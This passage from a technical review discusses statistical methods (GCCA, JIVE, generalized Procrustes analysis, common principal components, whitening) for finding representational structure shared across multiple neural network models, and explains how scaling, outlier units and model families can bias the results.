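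Keeping fewer components removes the problem only gradually. In a space of n − 1 dimensions, k subspaces of q dimensions each must share at least kq − (k − 1)(n − 1) dimensions, whatever the models have learned. With 200 inputs, two models must share a pattern once q reaches 100, and five models must share one once q reaches 160. Adding models therefore makes accidental intersections less likely. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) reviews theory that agrees with this.

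Even when nothing forces the subspaces to intersect, some patterns will nearly fit all the models by chance. For random subspaces that don't have to intersect, random-matrix theory puts the largest eigenvalue close to

1 + (k − 2)a + 2√( (k − 1)a(1 − a) ), where a = q/(n − 1).

For five unrelated models, this gives:

| Components kept per model | Largest eigenvalue by chance, 200 inputs | Largest eigenvalue by chance, 10,000 inputs |
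|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 199 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

With 50 components per model, an eigenvalue of 3.4 would be strong evidence of a shared pattern if it came from 10,000 inputs, but no evidence if it came from 200. Chanda and Madiraju (2026) faced a similar problem in *MOSAIC* with six models that turn microscope slides of tumours into vectors of 512 to 1,280 numbers. They had few slides relative to the size of the vectors, so they relied mainly on CKA and other geometric scores and treated the CCA scores as secondary.

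The number of components matters even when there are enough inputs, because GCCA gives a weak component the same weight as a strong one. In experiments by Sørensen and colleagues, MAX-VAR failed to find the common subspace when the data were only approximately low-rank, with weak noise in the other directions. An algorithm that takes each dataset's rank as an input still found it. But all the models can also share a weak component, so it is worth repeating the analysis with several values of q.

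Researchers can choose r, the number of shared patterns, by comparing the real eigenvalues with those from shuffled data. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GCCA to look for patterns common to the middle and late layers of a single model, Llama-3.1 70B, on a task of naming concepts from descriptions. They shuffled the inputs separately in each layer, repeated this 500 times, and counted how many real eigenvalues exceeded the 95th percentile of the corresponding shuffled ones. If every projection matrix were the identity, the real and shuffled eigenvalues would be equal and the test would keep no patterns.

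The readouts from different layers had correlations close to 1. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model has 8,192 hidden units per layer and the dataset only 1,854 concepts. The method as described doesn't reduce the rank before GCCA. It adds a small constant to stabilise the projection matrices, but this removes little unless the variances are also small. The researchers also removed or replaced the part of the activations inside the shared subspace and measured the effect on the model's answers, which is a better test of whether the subspace matters.

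Zheng and colleagues took more precautions when searching for patterns common to eleven languages inside one model. They reduced each language's activations to at most 64 principal components, so with 4,146 inputs, eleven unrelated sets of activations would give a largest eigenvalue of only about 1.9, out of a possible 11. To choose r, they fitted GCCA to half of the inputs and correlated the languages' readouts on the other half. They kept a pattern only if its weakest correlation between any two languages exceeded the level that shuffling produced.

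They then used the subspace to reduce hallucinations, in which a model describes objects that aren't in the image. At each generated token, they slightly shrank the part of the activations outside the shared subspace, while partly protecting directions that respond to the image. On one benchmark, this reduced the share of hallucinated objects by 7 to 14 per cent in three models. In the model with the largest reduction, changing the activations by the same amount along random, shared or visual directions reduced the share by at most 2.7 per cent, so the improvement seems to depend on the decomposition.

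### How close GCCA comes to CPCA

Of the methods in this section, GCCA is the closest analogue of CPCA. It finds patterns shared by all the models, however much variance each model has along them. But when several patterns fit equally well, GCCA identifies only the subspace they span. For example, the toy layer and the three-unit model both reproduce the patterns (1, 1, 0, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, 0, 1, −1)/2 exactly. Both patterns therefore have eigenvalue 2, and any rotation of the two is an equally good solution.

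The variances can settle which rotation to use. For each model, compute the r-by-r matrix

Kᵢ = G′XᵢXᵢ′G,

which is the model's Gram matrix within the shared subspace. If GCCA happens to return the sum and the difference of the two patterns, rescaled to length one, the two matrices are [20 12; 12 20] and [18 −14; −14 18]. They have the common axes (1, 1) and (1, −1), which lead back to the original patterns, with eigenvalues 32 and 8 in the toy layer and 4 and 32 in the other model. The Flury–Gautschi algorithm can find such axes for any number of models, and r is usually small enough for it to be fast. Its chi-square test still doesn't apply.

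CPCA and GCCA differ in what the models share. In CPCA, they share B, a set of directions over hidden units, and multiplying any new input's activations by B gives its scores in any group. In GCCA, they share G, which has one row for each input in the analysis and none for any other input. Each model keeps its own directions Wᵢ, which needn't be at right angles. More data make the estimate of B more precise, but each additional input adds a row to G.

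Held-out inputs are therefore more important for GCCA than for CPCA. The readouts W₁ to Wₖ may agree on the inputs used to fit them only because the models have many dimensions. If they also agree on held-out inputs, the models have something in common beyond the fitting inputs.

Chanda and Madiraju also tried joint PCA, a simpler method that applies ordinary PCA to all the activation matrices placed side by side. This finds the leading eigenvectors of the sum of the Gram matrices, so it is pooled PCA with inputs in place of hidden units. It has the same weakness as pooled PCA, because a pattern with large variance in one model can rank above a weaker one that all the models share.

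### Separating shared from model-specific parts

GCCA doesn't show how much of a model is left over once we remove the shared patterns. Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE), a method for datasets that describe the same people or samples in different ways, answers this directly. In Drexler, Risk and colleagues (2025), in *DeepJIVE*, the data for each source are the sum of a joint part, an individual part and noise. For activations, the model is

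Xᵢ = Z Aᵢ′ + Zᵢ Bᵢ′ + Eᵢ.

The matrix Z holds the joint scores, one row per input, and is the same for every model. Aᵢ holds model i's directions for those scores. Zᵢ and Bᵢ are the scores and directions of the individual part, and Eᵢ is noise. The columns of Zᵢ must be orthogonal to those of Z, so that no pattern counts as both joint and individual.

The original algorithm alternates between two steps. It subtracts the current individual parts and applies PCA to what remains of all the datasets together, then subtracts the joint part and applies PCA to each dataset separately. A faster version, Angular JIVE, reduces each dataset to its leading components, puts the score matrices side by side, and applies a singular value decomposition. If the columns of each score matrix are orthonormal, this is the same calculation as GCCA. To choose the number of joint patterns, Angular JIVE repeats the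 calculation on random matrices of the same size and records the largest singular value each time. It keeps the patterns whose singular values in the real data exceed the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

For the three models that share one axis and have one more each, JIVE would classify half of every model's variance as joint and half as individual. When each pair shares a different axis, JIVE finds no joint part, even though every axis belongs to two models. Unlike multi-context PCA, JIVE has no category for patterns that only some models share.

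The result also depends on the chosen ranks. Drexler and colleagues warn that with too few joint patterns, shared information ends up in the individual parts, and with too many, individual information ends up in the joint part. They replace the linear maps with neural networks and apply the method to two kinds of brain scan from an Alzheimer's study. A nonlinear version might find common structure in AI models that GCCA misses, but more flexible maps also make accidental agreement more likely.

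### Generalized Procrustes analysis

GCCA can stretch some of a model's directions and shrink others. Generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA), which Gower published in 1975, allows only a rotation for each model, so it preserves all distances between inputs. It looks for rotations R₁ to Rₖ and a consensus C, an inputs-by-dimensions table, that minimise

sumᵢ ‖XᵢRᵢ − C‖².

The algorithm improves the rotations and the consensus in turn:

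1. Centre each model's activations and give all the models the same width, either by keeping the same number of principal components or by adding columns of zeros. Many researchers also scale each matrix to length one.
2. Start with one model's activations, or the average of all of them, as the consensus C.
3. For each model, compute the singular value decomposition Xᵢ′C = PSQ′ and set Rᵢ = PQ′. This is ordinary Procrustes alignment to the current consensus.
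4. Replace C with the average of the rotated activations, and return to step 3 until C stops changing.

The procedure never increases the total error, though it may stop at a local minimum. It gives one rotation per model, the consensus, and each model's distance from the consensus on each input. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) describes the consensus as a barycentre, meaning the average of the models' shapes, ignoring rotation and scale.

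If the Gram matrices have common axes, the consensus has them too. Adding a column of zeros to the toy layer makes it as wide as the three-unit model. One model's singular values are √32 and √8, and the other's are √4 and √32. GPA lines up the matching patterns and averages their singular values, which gives 3.83 and 4.24. PCA of the consensus then recovers both patterns, and projecting each model onto them shows how much the variances differ.

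Achara and colleagues compared GPA with GCCA on several tasks. GCCA was better at retrieval (finding an input's vector in one model from its vector in another) because it can suppress directions on which the models differ. GPA is better suited to tasks that depend on each model's own geometry. They propose a compromise that starts with GPA and then trains a small network, shared by all the models, to move each input's vectors towards their average direction.

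One of their experiments shows how little GPA changes a model. They clustered short user requests by intent, using the embeddings of ten multilingual models. Agreement with the true intents averaged 0.198 before alignment, 0.198 after GPA and 0.194 after GCCA, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first two should be equal apart from random variation, because a rotation doesn't alter the distances the clustering algorithm uses.

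A consensus can also connect models that are hard to align directly. Achara and colleagues trained two image classifiers on such different versions of the same dataset that a direct rotation between them worked poorly. Mapping between them through a consensus that included other models worked better, and accuracy rose with each group of models they added. Adding a new model to an existing consensus takes only one more rotation, and in their tests this worked almost as well as refitting all the rotations.

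### Five language models in one space

Gabriel and colleagues used GPA to put five language models into one space. Four are transformers, and the fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which carries information about earlier text forward in a state of fixed size. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts, and for the main analysis they used the 160 in each set that were neither code nor in a foreign language.

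They fitted the space to 128 of these texts, reducing each model to 100 principal components and then rotating it, and tested it on the other 32. The test takes a text's vector from one model and checks whether the nearest vector from another model belongs to the same text. Guessing would succeed 3 per cent of the time. They repeated this five times, so that every text served once as a test, and compared GPA with separate linear maps between each pair of models:

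| | GPA | Pairwise linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, first set of texts | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| Last layer, second set of texts | 0.928 | 0.854 |
| Middle layers, first set of texts | 0.26–0.40 | 0.56–0.67 |

The last-layer result probably reflects the small number of texts. A linear map between two models with 2,048 dimensions has about 4.2 million weights, far more than 128 texts can determine. Restricting the map to rotations prevents much of the overfitting. In the middle layers, the same restriction seems to exclude the maps that would work. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that rotation is enough only where the models have converged.

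Another reason may be that the first two principal components hold 98 to 99.8 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the four transformers. GPA doesn't rescale the components, so these two largely determine both the rotations and the distances between texts. It is hard to tell 32 texts apart in two dimensions. The experiment didn't include GPA on whitened activations, so it can't separate the two explanations.

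The number of texts also limits what the study can show about the size of the shared space. Accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and levelled off at 200. Gabriel and colleagues first attributed the plateau to the models, then realized that 128 centred texts can vary along at most 127 dimensions, so any further dimensions were empty.

The space worked for some kinds of text left out of the fit, but not for others. In groups of ten texts, where chance accuracy is 0.10, accuracy was 0.90 for both commands and bare lists, and 0.30 for mathematical expressions. Including code and foreign-language texts in the fit raised accuracy on new examples of them from 0.45 to 0.84, and lowered it on the original categories by only 0.02. The shared space therefore depends partly on which texts are used to fit it. Later controls overturned some of the study's other results, including an apparent link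 between a question's position in the space and whether a model answered it correctly.

### Agreement on single inputs

Saha and colleagues used the same alternating algorithm, which they call barycentric alignment, to find which inputs models represent similarly. After fitting the rotations, they applied them to the models' vectors for new inputs and, for each input, averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of models. An input's consistency score doesn't depend on the other test inputs, because the rotations are already fixed.

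Their largest vision pool has 21 image classifiers. They fitted the rotations to 45,000 images and tested them on 5,000 others. Depending on the classifier, the nearest vector in another model belonged to the same image 64 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 0.02 per cent by guessing. For twelve language models and 300 new sentences, the range was 55 to 97 per cent. This matching was generally more accurate in pools of similar models, such as several versions of one architecture.

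The consistency scores were similar across pools. The images on which convolutional networks agreed with one another were mostly the same as those for transformers, and the same was true of large and small models. Scores from image networks with random weights were largely unrelated to those from trained networks. Scores from language models with random weights had a weak positive relation to those from trained ones, which may come from how models split text into tokens. Learning therefore accounts for most of the pattern, though not quite all of it for language models.

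Models agreed most on typical images of a category and on sentences that were predictable to a language model. Agreement was only weakly related to predictability, with a partial correlation of 0.19 after controlling for other properties of the sentences. For images, agreement was not significantly related to how easily people remember, name or recognize the objects.

The score still depends on the inputs used for fitting. When Saha and colleagues left a whole category of images out of the fit, the scores for that category were largely uncorrelated with those from a fit that included it. So a low score for an unusual input may mean that the rotations don't generalize to it, rather than that the models represent it differently.

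They also aligned two vision models with two language models, using only 800 images and their captions. On 200 new pairs, the shared space matched captions to the right image 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of images and captions. That is a difference of only three pairs. CLIP was clearly better at matching images to the right caption, at 58.0 per cent against 41.5. The vision and language models must already have had much of this structure in common, because 800 pairs are far too few to create it.

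### The agreement matrix of 44 encoders

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. They reduced each model's vectors to 500 principal components, whitened them, and fitted one rotation for each pair of models on 10,000 matched inputs. On another 10,000, they measured how similar the direction from one input to another is in the two models. If aᵢ and aⱼ are one model's vectors for two inputs, and bᵢ and bⱼ are the other's, the displacement similarity is the cosine between aᵢ − aⱼ and bᵢ − bⱼ.

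They measured it for single images and captions, and for concepts such as "dog", whose vectors are averages over many examples:

| Models compared | Single inputs, 20 dimensions | Single inputs, 100 dimensions | Single inputs, 500 dimensions | Concepts, 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

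The similarity was near zero for networks with random weights, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Averaging removes details of particular examples, which may explain the higher values for concepts. But the concepts came from different datasets than the single inputs, which may account for part of the difference.

After whitening, the displacement similarity is roughly the average canonical correlation over the retained dimensions. It falls as more dimensions are retained because the smaller principal components are less alike across models and whitening gives them the same weight as the larger ones. Since the value depends on how many dimensions are retained, no single column of the table gives the true similarity of the models.

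Shang and colleagues emphasize that displacements, the differences between two inputs' vectors, agree better across models than positions. The cosine between two models' vectors for the same concept was only 0.41 for two vision models, 0.36 for two language models and 0.25 for one of each. However, they added each model's average back before measuring positions, and this average cancels out of a displacement. For centred vectors, the two measures would be about equal, because taking the difference between two unrelated inputs doubles both the part the models share and the squared lengths. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences between the models' averages.

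To separate what all the models share from what they don't, the researchers rotated the whitened models together with GPA. If Zᵢ is model i's activations after these steps, the cross-model agreement matrix is

S = average of Zᵢ′Zⱼ / (n − 1) over all pairs of different models.

For a unit vector v, v′Sv is the average correlation between two models' scores along v. The eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues span the shared subspace, and those with the smallest eigenvalues span what the researchers call the private subspace. An eigenvalue of 1 means all the models have identical scores along that direction.

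The matrix is closely related to the GPA consensus. Because every Zᵢ has the identity as its covariance matrix,

S = ( k C′C/(n − 1) − I ) / (k − 1).

The eigenvectors of S are therefore the principal axes of the consensus C. Like GCCA, this method ranks directions by how well the models agree rather than by how much the models vary along them, so it can't recover the variances that CPCA estimates. It also doesn't test whether a direction is shared or private, because the researcher decides how many eigenvectors to put in each group.

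When the two subspaces were the same size, a linear classifier identified the contents of images more accurately from the shared subspace than from the private one. Shang and colleagues interpret the private part as capabilities specific to each model. To support this, they added features from DINO, a vision model, to CLIP, which improved CLIP's accuracy on most tests. But they added DINO's whole representation, not only its private part, so the improvement doesn't show where in the representation those capabilities lie.

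## Keeping one model's variance from deciding the result

Shang and colleagues whitened all 44 encoders before aligning them, so that each had the same total variance. Without a step like this, the model with the largest activations can almost entirely determine the shared axes. Biologists had the same problem when comparing related groups of animals.

### Cichlid fish from three lakes

Parsons, Cooper and Albertson (2009), in *Limits of Principal Components Analysis for Producing a Common Trait Space*, studied the head shapes of cichlid fish from three African lakes. An earlier study by Young and colleagues had compared the lakes along the axes of one pooled PCA. Parsons and colleagues ran a PCA for each lake and another for all the fish together, then checked how well the first five pooled axes matched each lake's own. Their measure of misfit runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for none,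 and a small p-value means that the two sets of axes are related:

| Lake | Misfit, directions only | p | Misfit, including variances | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 0.548 | < 0.01 | 0.624 | < 0.01 |
| Tanganyika | 0.637 | < 0.01 | 0.874 | 0.081 |
| Victoria | 0.796 | 0.072 | 0.991 | 1.0 |

The pooled axes didn't fit any lake closely, but they fitted Malawi best and Victoria worst. Parsons and colleagues conclude that Malawi and Tanganyika had more influence on them, and warn that the most variable groups will generally bias such an analysis. Equal sample sizes don't prevent this, because a group's variance doesn't depend on how many fish it contains. But the article doesn't give each lake's total variance, so the table is better evidence that the lakes had unequal influence than that variance was the cause.

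They also tested the pooled method on a known difference. They removed the leading axis, which held 23.7 per cent of the variance, from a copy of the data, then analysed the original and the copy as two groups. Young and colleagues' method sorts each group's scores on the leading pooled axis, plots one sorted list against the other and fits a line. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would mean that the groups vary in the same way. The fitted line had a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of 0.02, although the copy lacked the original's main axis.

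The likely reason is that pooling halves the variance along the removed axis, to about 12 per cent of the original total, because only one of the two groups varies along it. If the second axis held more than that, it became the leading pooled axis, and the two groups are identical along it. Pooling can therefore hide a large difference between groups as well as give one of them too much influence.

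### Why the scale of a model doesn't affect CPCA

In the earlier example, both models have variances of 4 and 1, and their axes are 20 degrees apart. Multiplying the first model's covariance matrix by 100, as if its activations were ten times as large, doesn't change either model's axes. But pooled PCA now puts the leading axis 0.2 degrees from the first model's, so the second model has almost no effect on the result. If we divide each matrix by its total variance before averaging, the leading axis lies halfway between the two models' leading axes, 10 degrees from each.

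Maximum-likelihood CPCA also gives 10 degrees when the models have equal numbers of rows, and it does so without any rescaling. If we multiply one group's matrix Sₖ by a positive number a, that group's term in F(B), the criterion that CPCA minimises, becomes

nₖ sumⱼ log(a bⱼ′Sₖbⱼ) = nₖ p log a + nₖ sumⱼ log(bⱼ′Sₖbⱼ).

The extra term, nₖ p log a, is the same for every choice of axes, so the best B does not change. The estimated variances in that group are a times as large, so the difference in scale still appears in the results. Congedo, Afsari and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Joint Diagonalization and Geometric Mean of Symmetric Positive Definite Matrices*, state this property for a more general criterion, which also allows axes that aren't at right angles. They wanted it for signals such as recordings of brain activity.

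Least-squares joint diagonalization doesn't have this property. It squares the covariances, so multiplying a matrix by 100 multiplies its influence by 10,000, and the leading axis ends up about 0.001 degrees from the first model's.

### What can still dominate CPCA

The likelihood weights each group by nᵢ. If the first model has ten times as many rows as the second, the leading common axis lies 1.1 degrees from the first model's. Weighting by sample size makes sense when samples are small, because the larger sample gives more precise estimates of its axes. With 100,000 rows or more per model, sampling error is usually small for both models, and the weights mostly reflect how many tokens the researcher happened to run. De Vlaming and Slob (2021), in *Joint Approximate Diagonalization under Orthogonality Constraints*, drop the weights because they don't assume that their matrices are sample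 covariance matrices. For comparing models, equal weights seem the better default when estimating the axes, although the likelihood-ratio test still needs nᵢ.

Very small variances are a less obvious problem. Suppose that both models have equal numbers of rows and a leading variance of 4, but the first model's smaller variance is 0.04 and the second's is 1. The first model has slightly less total variance, yet it almost completely determines the common axes, and the leading common axis is only 0.3 degrees from the first model's own. This happens because the fit uses the logarithm of each variance, so relative changes matter. Turning the axes 10 degrees away from the first model's would quadruple its smaller variance, from 0.04 to 0.16, while the same turn away from the second model's axes would raise its smaller variance only from 1 to 1.09.

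One remedy is to add a constant ρ, called a ridge, to every diagonal entry of each covariance matrix. This adds ρ to the variance in every direction without changing the axes, so very small variances no longer produce such large relative changes. De Vlaming and Slob use a ridge because they replace each matrix with a low-rank approximation, whose logarithm would otherwise be undefined. Their default ρ is 1 plus the average variance per dimension that the approximation discards. A fixed ridge has a larger effect on a model with small activations, so we should first scale the models to have equal total variance.

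To handle near-zero variances, Chen and Seghouane add a small constant ε to the denominator of their weight for each pair of axes, changing it from λⱼλₘ to λⱼλₘ + ε. If a group's variances are so small that ε is most of the denominator, the group's influence again depends on its scale.

The table compares the methods on three versions of the example. Each entry is the angle in degrees between the estimated leading axis and the first model's own leading axis. An angle of 0 means that the first model alone determines the estimate, and 10 means that the models have equal influence.

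| Method | First matrix × 100 | First model has 10 times the rows | First model's smaller variance is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled PCA, weighted by rows | 0.2 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Pooled PCA, equal total variance and equal weights | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Least squares, weighted by rows | 0.001 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Maximum likelihood, weighted by rows | 10 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Maximum likelihood, equal weights | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
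| The same, with equal total variance and a ridge | 10 | 10 | 4.0 |

The ridge in the last row is half of each model's total variance, or its average variance per unit. Pooled PCA with equal total variance gives the most even results here, but it can't find the axes for a pair such as [5 3; 3 5] and [5 −3; −3 5]. For hidden layers, it seems safest to drop directions in which every model has very little variance, then use maximum likelihood with equal weights and a modest ridge.

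### Scaling models before pooling them

When the models have different coordinates, most joint methods sum or average some quantity across models, so differences in scale can again affect the result. The simplest remedy is to divide each model's Gram matrix by its total variance. This removes differences in size, but a model that concentrates its variance in a few directions still has more influence on the leading axis.

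Gabriel and colleagues compared five language models, four transformers and Mamba. In the transformers' middle layers, two components account for almost all the variance, and the first alone accounts for at least 49 per cent. In the middle of Mamba, the first two components together account for only 10 to 20 per cent. Even if the total variance were equal, each transformer's first component would therefore have more than twice the variance of Mamba's.

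Multiple factor analysis, which Brigitte Escofier and Jérôme Pagès developed in the 1980s, instead divides each table's variances by that table's largest variance. Every model's leading axis then has a variance of 1, so no model can set the first shared axis just by having one very strong direction. However, a model with many directions of similar strength then has the largest total. In the example, Mamba's total would be at least 5 and each transformer's about 2 at most, so Mamba could have more influence on the later axes.

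STATIS, a method from the 1970s, also gives each model a weight. It builds a models-by-models table of the cosines between Gram matrices, which are linear CKA values if the matrices are centred. The table's leading eigenvector gives the weights for averaging the Gram matrices. Models that resemble the others get high weights and unusual models get low ones. This helps if an unusual model is faulty, perhaps because of an error in extracting its activations, but it also reduces the influence of a model that is simply different.

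Even the simplest form of scaling removes differences in overall variance, which may be real results. For example, fine-tuning might double all the variances in a layer. Researchers can keep this information by reporting each model's scaling factor alongside the shared axes. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) does something similar when it compares a model's embeddings of clean and perturbed inputs. It scales both sets to the same size to find the rotation, then reports the scale factor that best fits one set to the other, so that readers can tell a change in size from a change in shape.

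### Whitening and its cost

Whitening stops variance from dominating the result, but it leaves CPCA with nothing to compare. Each whitened covariance matrix is the identity matrix, so every direction is an equally good principal axis. The likelihood criterion then has the same value for every B, and any models would appear to have common axes. After whitening, shared axes can be found only by using paired inputs.

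Shang and colleagues argue for whitening with an artificial example in which a two-dimensional representation should encode two concepts. Their score measures how much of the representation is explained by the sum of the two concepts' separate effects. In one case, the representation contains nothing about the second concept, yet the score is a misleading 0.991, because the direction for the first concept holds almost all the variance and the weaker direction barely affects the score. After whitening, the score falls to 0.564.

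Whitening causes the opposite error when the weaker direction is noise. If we whiten 500 components, each then accounts for 0.2 per cent of the variance, whether it originally held 30 per cent or 0.001 per cent. This is a reason to keep fewer components or to use a ridge.

Ridge-regularised whitening divides the activations along each axis by √(λ + ρ) instead of √λ, where λ is the original variance. The new variance is λ/(λ + ρ), which is close to 1 for strong directions and close to 0 for weak ones. Here is the effect of each kind of scaling on a model with four variances, using ρ = 1:

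| Scaling | λ = 100 | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by total variance | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Divide by largest variance | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Whiten with a ridge | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| Whiten fully | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ridge connects two methods from earlier sections if we whiten every model in this way and add up the Gram matrices. As ρ approaches zero, each Gram matrix approaches the model's projection matrix, and the sum gives the same patterns as GCCA. As ρ becomes very large, the patterns approach those of joint PCA, which weights them by variance. This method requires choosing ρ. Setting it to a fixed fraction of each model's average variance at least treats models with large and small activations alike, and repeating the analysis with a ρ ten times larger shows how much the results depend on the choice.

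Once the models' representations are whitened, there is little reason to allow more than a rotation when aligning them. Shang and colleagues simulated pairs of whitened 64-dimensional representations with a known correlation and measured their similarity on new data. When the true correlation was 0.1, alignment by rotation gave 0.093, allowing a separate scale for each dimension gave 0.131, and allowing any linear map gave 0.151. The more flexible methods therefore exaggerated weak similarities, even when fitted on 50,000 inputs.

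### Does a Procrustes consensus favour one model?

Gabriel and colleagues average the models' activations without rescaling them, so their shared space depends most on the model with the largest activations. They describe the space as having "no model privileged", which is true in the sense that no model is the fixed target of the rotations.

Suppose five models have been aligned, and the cosine between any two of their activation matrices is 0.5. If all five matrices have the same norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), each has a cosine of 0.77 with the consensus. If one model's norm is ten times the others', its cosine with the consensus rises to 0.98 and theirs fall to 0.61. The procedure then rotates the other four models towards a consensus very close to the model with the larger norm, so that model effectively serves as the reference.

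Whether one model's variance decided the result in the five-model study depends on the models' norms. Differences in norm don't affect the retrieval test directly, because it uses cosines between vectors, but they do affect the rotations. All 20 accuracies at the last layer were between 0.77 and 0.99 on the first set of texts, and swapping the two models in a pair changed the accuracy by at most 0.06. So the space worked reasonably well for every pair. But this doesn't show that the models had equal influence, because aligning everything to one well-chosen model could also work well.

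Two other studies from 2026 handled scale differently. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* and *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* both give every model a norm of 1 before fitting the consensus. This is the same as dividing each covariance matrix by its total variance, apart from a constant that all the models share.

Saha and colleagues don't mention a scaling step when they describe their alignment, but they may have rescaled the activations beforehand, because the differences they report between aligned models are only about 0.01 to 0.03 per dimension. Scaling to a norm of 1 takes one line of code, so it makes sense to do it by default and to report it.

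### Outlier units within one model

Scaling models to equal norms doesn't help much if a single hidden unit holds most of one model's variance. Suppose model A has one unit with variance 9,000 and 1,000 units with variance 1, while model B has 1,001 units with variance 1. Before scaling, model A's large unit dominates the pooled analysis. After scaling to equal total variance, it still does, and model A's other units now have only about a tenth of the variance of model B's. Model A therefore determines the leading axis but has little influence on the others.

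Language models can have this problem. As described earlier, a few hidden dimensions with extremely large activations dominated the CKA between two Qwen3 models. Single tokens can also dominate a comparison. In three of the five models Gabriel and colleagues studied, the first token of every text had the largest activations. They attribute this to an attention sink, a token that receives much of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. When they represented each text by a single token, the texts sometimes collapsed onto one axis, so they averaged over all the tokens instead.

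Averaging reduces the effect of such a token but may not remove it. If the first token's activations are huge and nearly the same in every text, they make up a larger part of the average in a short text than in a long one. The leading axis of the averages could then largely measure text length. Gabriel and colleagues checked for this kind of confound and found correlations of at most 0.18 between differences in length and the models' distances between texts. Length therefore doesn't explain why the models agree, but it might still contribute to the variance of a middle layer. An easy way to test this is to leave the first token out of the average.

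For outlier units, the usual statistical remedy is to divide each unit by its standard deviation. This is risky in CPCA, because it changes the axes. The matrices [5 3; 3 5] and [6 2; 2 3] have no common axes. Standardising each model separately turns them into

[1 0.6; 0.6 1] and [1 0.47; 0.47 1],

which both have the axes (1, 1) and (1, −1). In fact, any two models with two correlated units would have common axes after this step, whatever their original covariance matrices were. With more units, agreement is no longer automatic, but standardising can still create common axes or destroy them. In a residual stream, the result also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Removing the few outlier units from every checkpoint, and reporting how much of each checkpoint's variance they held, changes less and is easier to explain.

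### Many versions of one model

A family of similar models can dominate the result even when every model has the same variance and the same number of rows. Saha and colleagues' pool of twelve language models contains five versions of Qwen2.5, three of OpenLLaMA, three of Llama 3 and one of Gemma 2. If we applied GCCA to this pool, a pattern that all five Qwen models reproduced perfectly and the other seven didn't reproduce at all would have an eigenvalue of 5. It would rank above a pattern that all twelve models reproduced 40 per cent as well, which would have an eigenvalue of 12 × 0.4 = 4.8.

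We can correct this by giving each family the same total weight, so that each Qwen model counts for one fifth and Gemma for one. The Qwen pattern then has an eigenvalue of 1 and the widely shared pattern has 1.6. But an error in the only Gemma model now affects the result five times as much as an error in one Qwen model. We also have to decide what counts as a family. Models from different companies may share much of their training text, and two sizes of one model may differ considerably.

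STATIS weights make the problem worse. If three of five models are near-copies, with cosines of 1 between their Gram matrices, and all other cosines are 0.4, equal weights give the three copies 60 per cent of the average. STATIS weights raise this to 72 per cent because the copies resemble each other.

Saha and colleagues found that the larger family didn't always fit the shared space better. Matching accuracy on new sentences was 97 per cent for Gemma, the only model of its family, but between 55 and 93 per cent for the five Qwen models. Family size could still have influenced the consensus itself, because accuracy also depends on how clearly each model separates the sentences.

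The medical study had a similar imbalance. Seven of its 18 models were designed for microscope slides of tissue, though the inputs in the main comparison were chest X-rays. The study also fitted a separate consensus for these seven models and for each of two smaller groups, which is a sensible precaution. Models further from the overall consensus agreed less with the other 17, with a rank correlation of −0.889. Some correlation of this kind is inevitable because the consensus is the average of the same models, and it would appear even if one family had dominated that average.

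Late checkpoints can dominate a comparison across training in the same way. If a researcher saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the model changes quickly at first and slowly later, most of them will be nearly identical ones from late in training. The common axes will then be close to those of the final model. Choosing checkpoints so that each differs from the next by about the same amount gives the early stages more influence.

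### How to detect a dominant model

The simplest check is Franks and Hoff's ratio, which divides the variance that the shared axes explain in each model by the maximum possible for that number of axes. In the example with the first matrix multiplied by 100, the pooled leading axis reaches 100 per cent of the maximum for the first model and 91 per cent for the second. When the matrices are scaled to equal total variance, it reaches 98 per cent for both. The second model's figure is high even when the first model almost completely determines the axis, so the gap between models matters more than whether each figure looks high.

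Refitting the shared axes without each model in turn is a more sensitive check. In the same example, leaving out the second model moves the leading axis by 0.2 degrees, but leaving out the first moves it by 19.8. After scaling, leaving out either one moves it by 10 degrees. For larger subspaces, Krzanowski's sum of squared cosines can measure the change. Refitting the axes to all the models on random halves of the texts shows how much of the change could be sampling error.

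Leaving out one model may change the result a lot because that model has a strong pattern that the others share only weakly, so a large change doesn't prove that something is wrong. A small change can also be misleading, because leaving out one of five near-copies has almost no effect. It is therefore worth leaving out whole model families as well as single models.

*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence* includes a related test on four vision models. It fits the consensus to three of them and records how much they disagree on each of 1,024 images, then measures how far the fourth model is from that consensus on the same images. The correlation between the two measures was 0.33 when the fourth model was MAE, 0.21 for DINOv2, 0.43 for CLIP and 0.26 for a fine-tuned version of CLIP. All four correlations are positive, so the models disagree more on some images than others regardless of which three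 set the consensus. But disagreement among the three explains only 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in the fourth model's distance. Leaving out both versions of CLIP would be a stricter test, because leaving out one keeps a close relative in the consensus.

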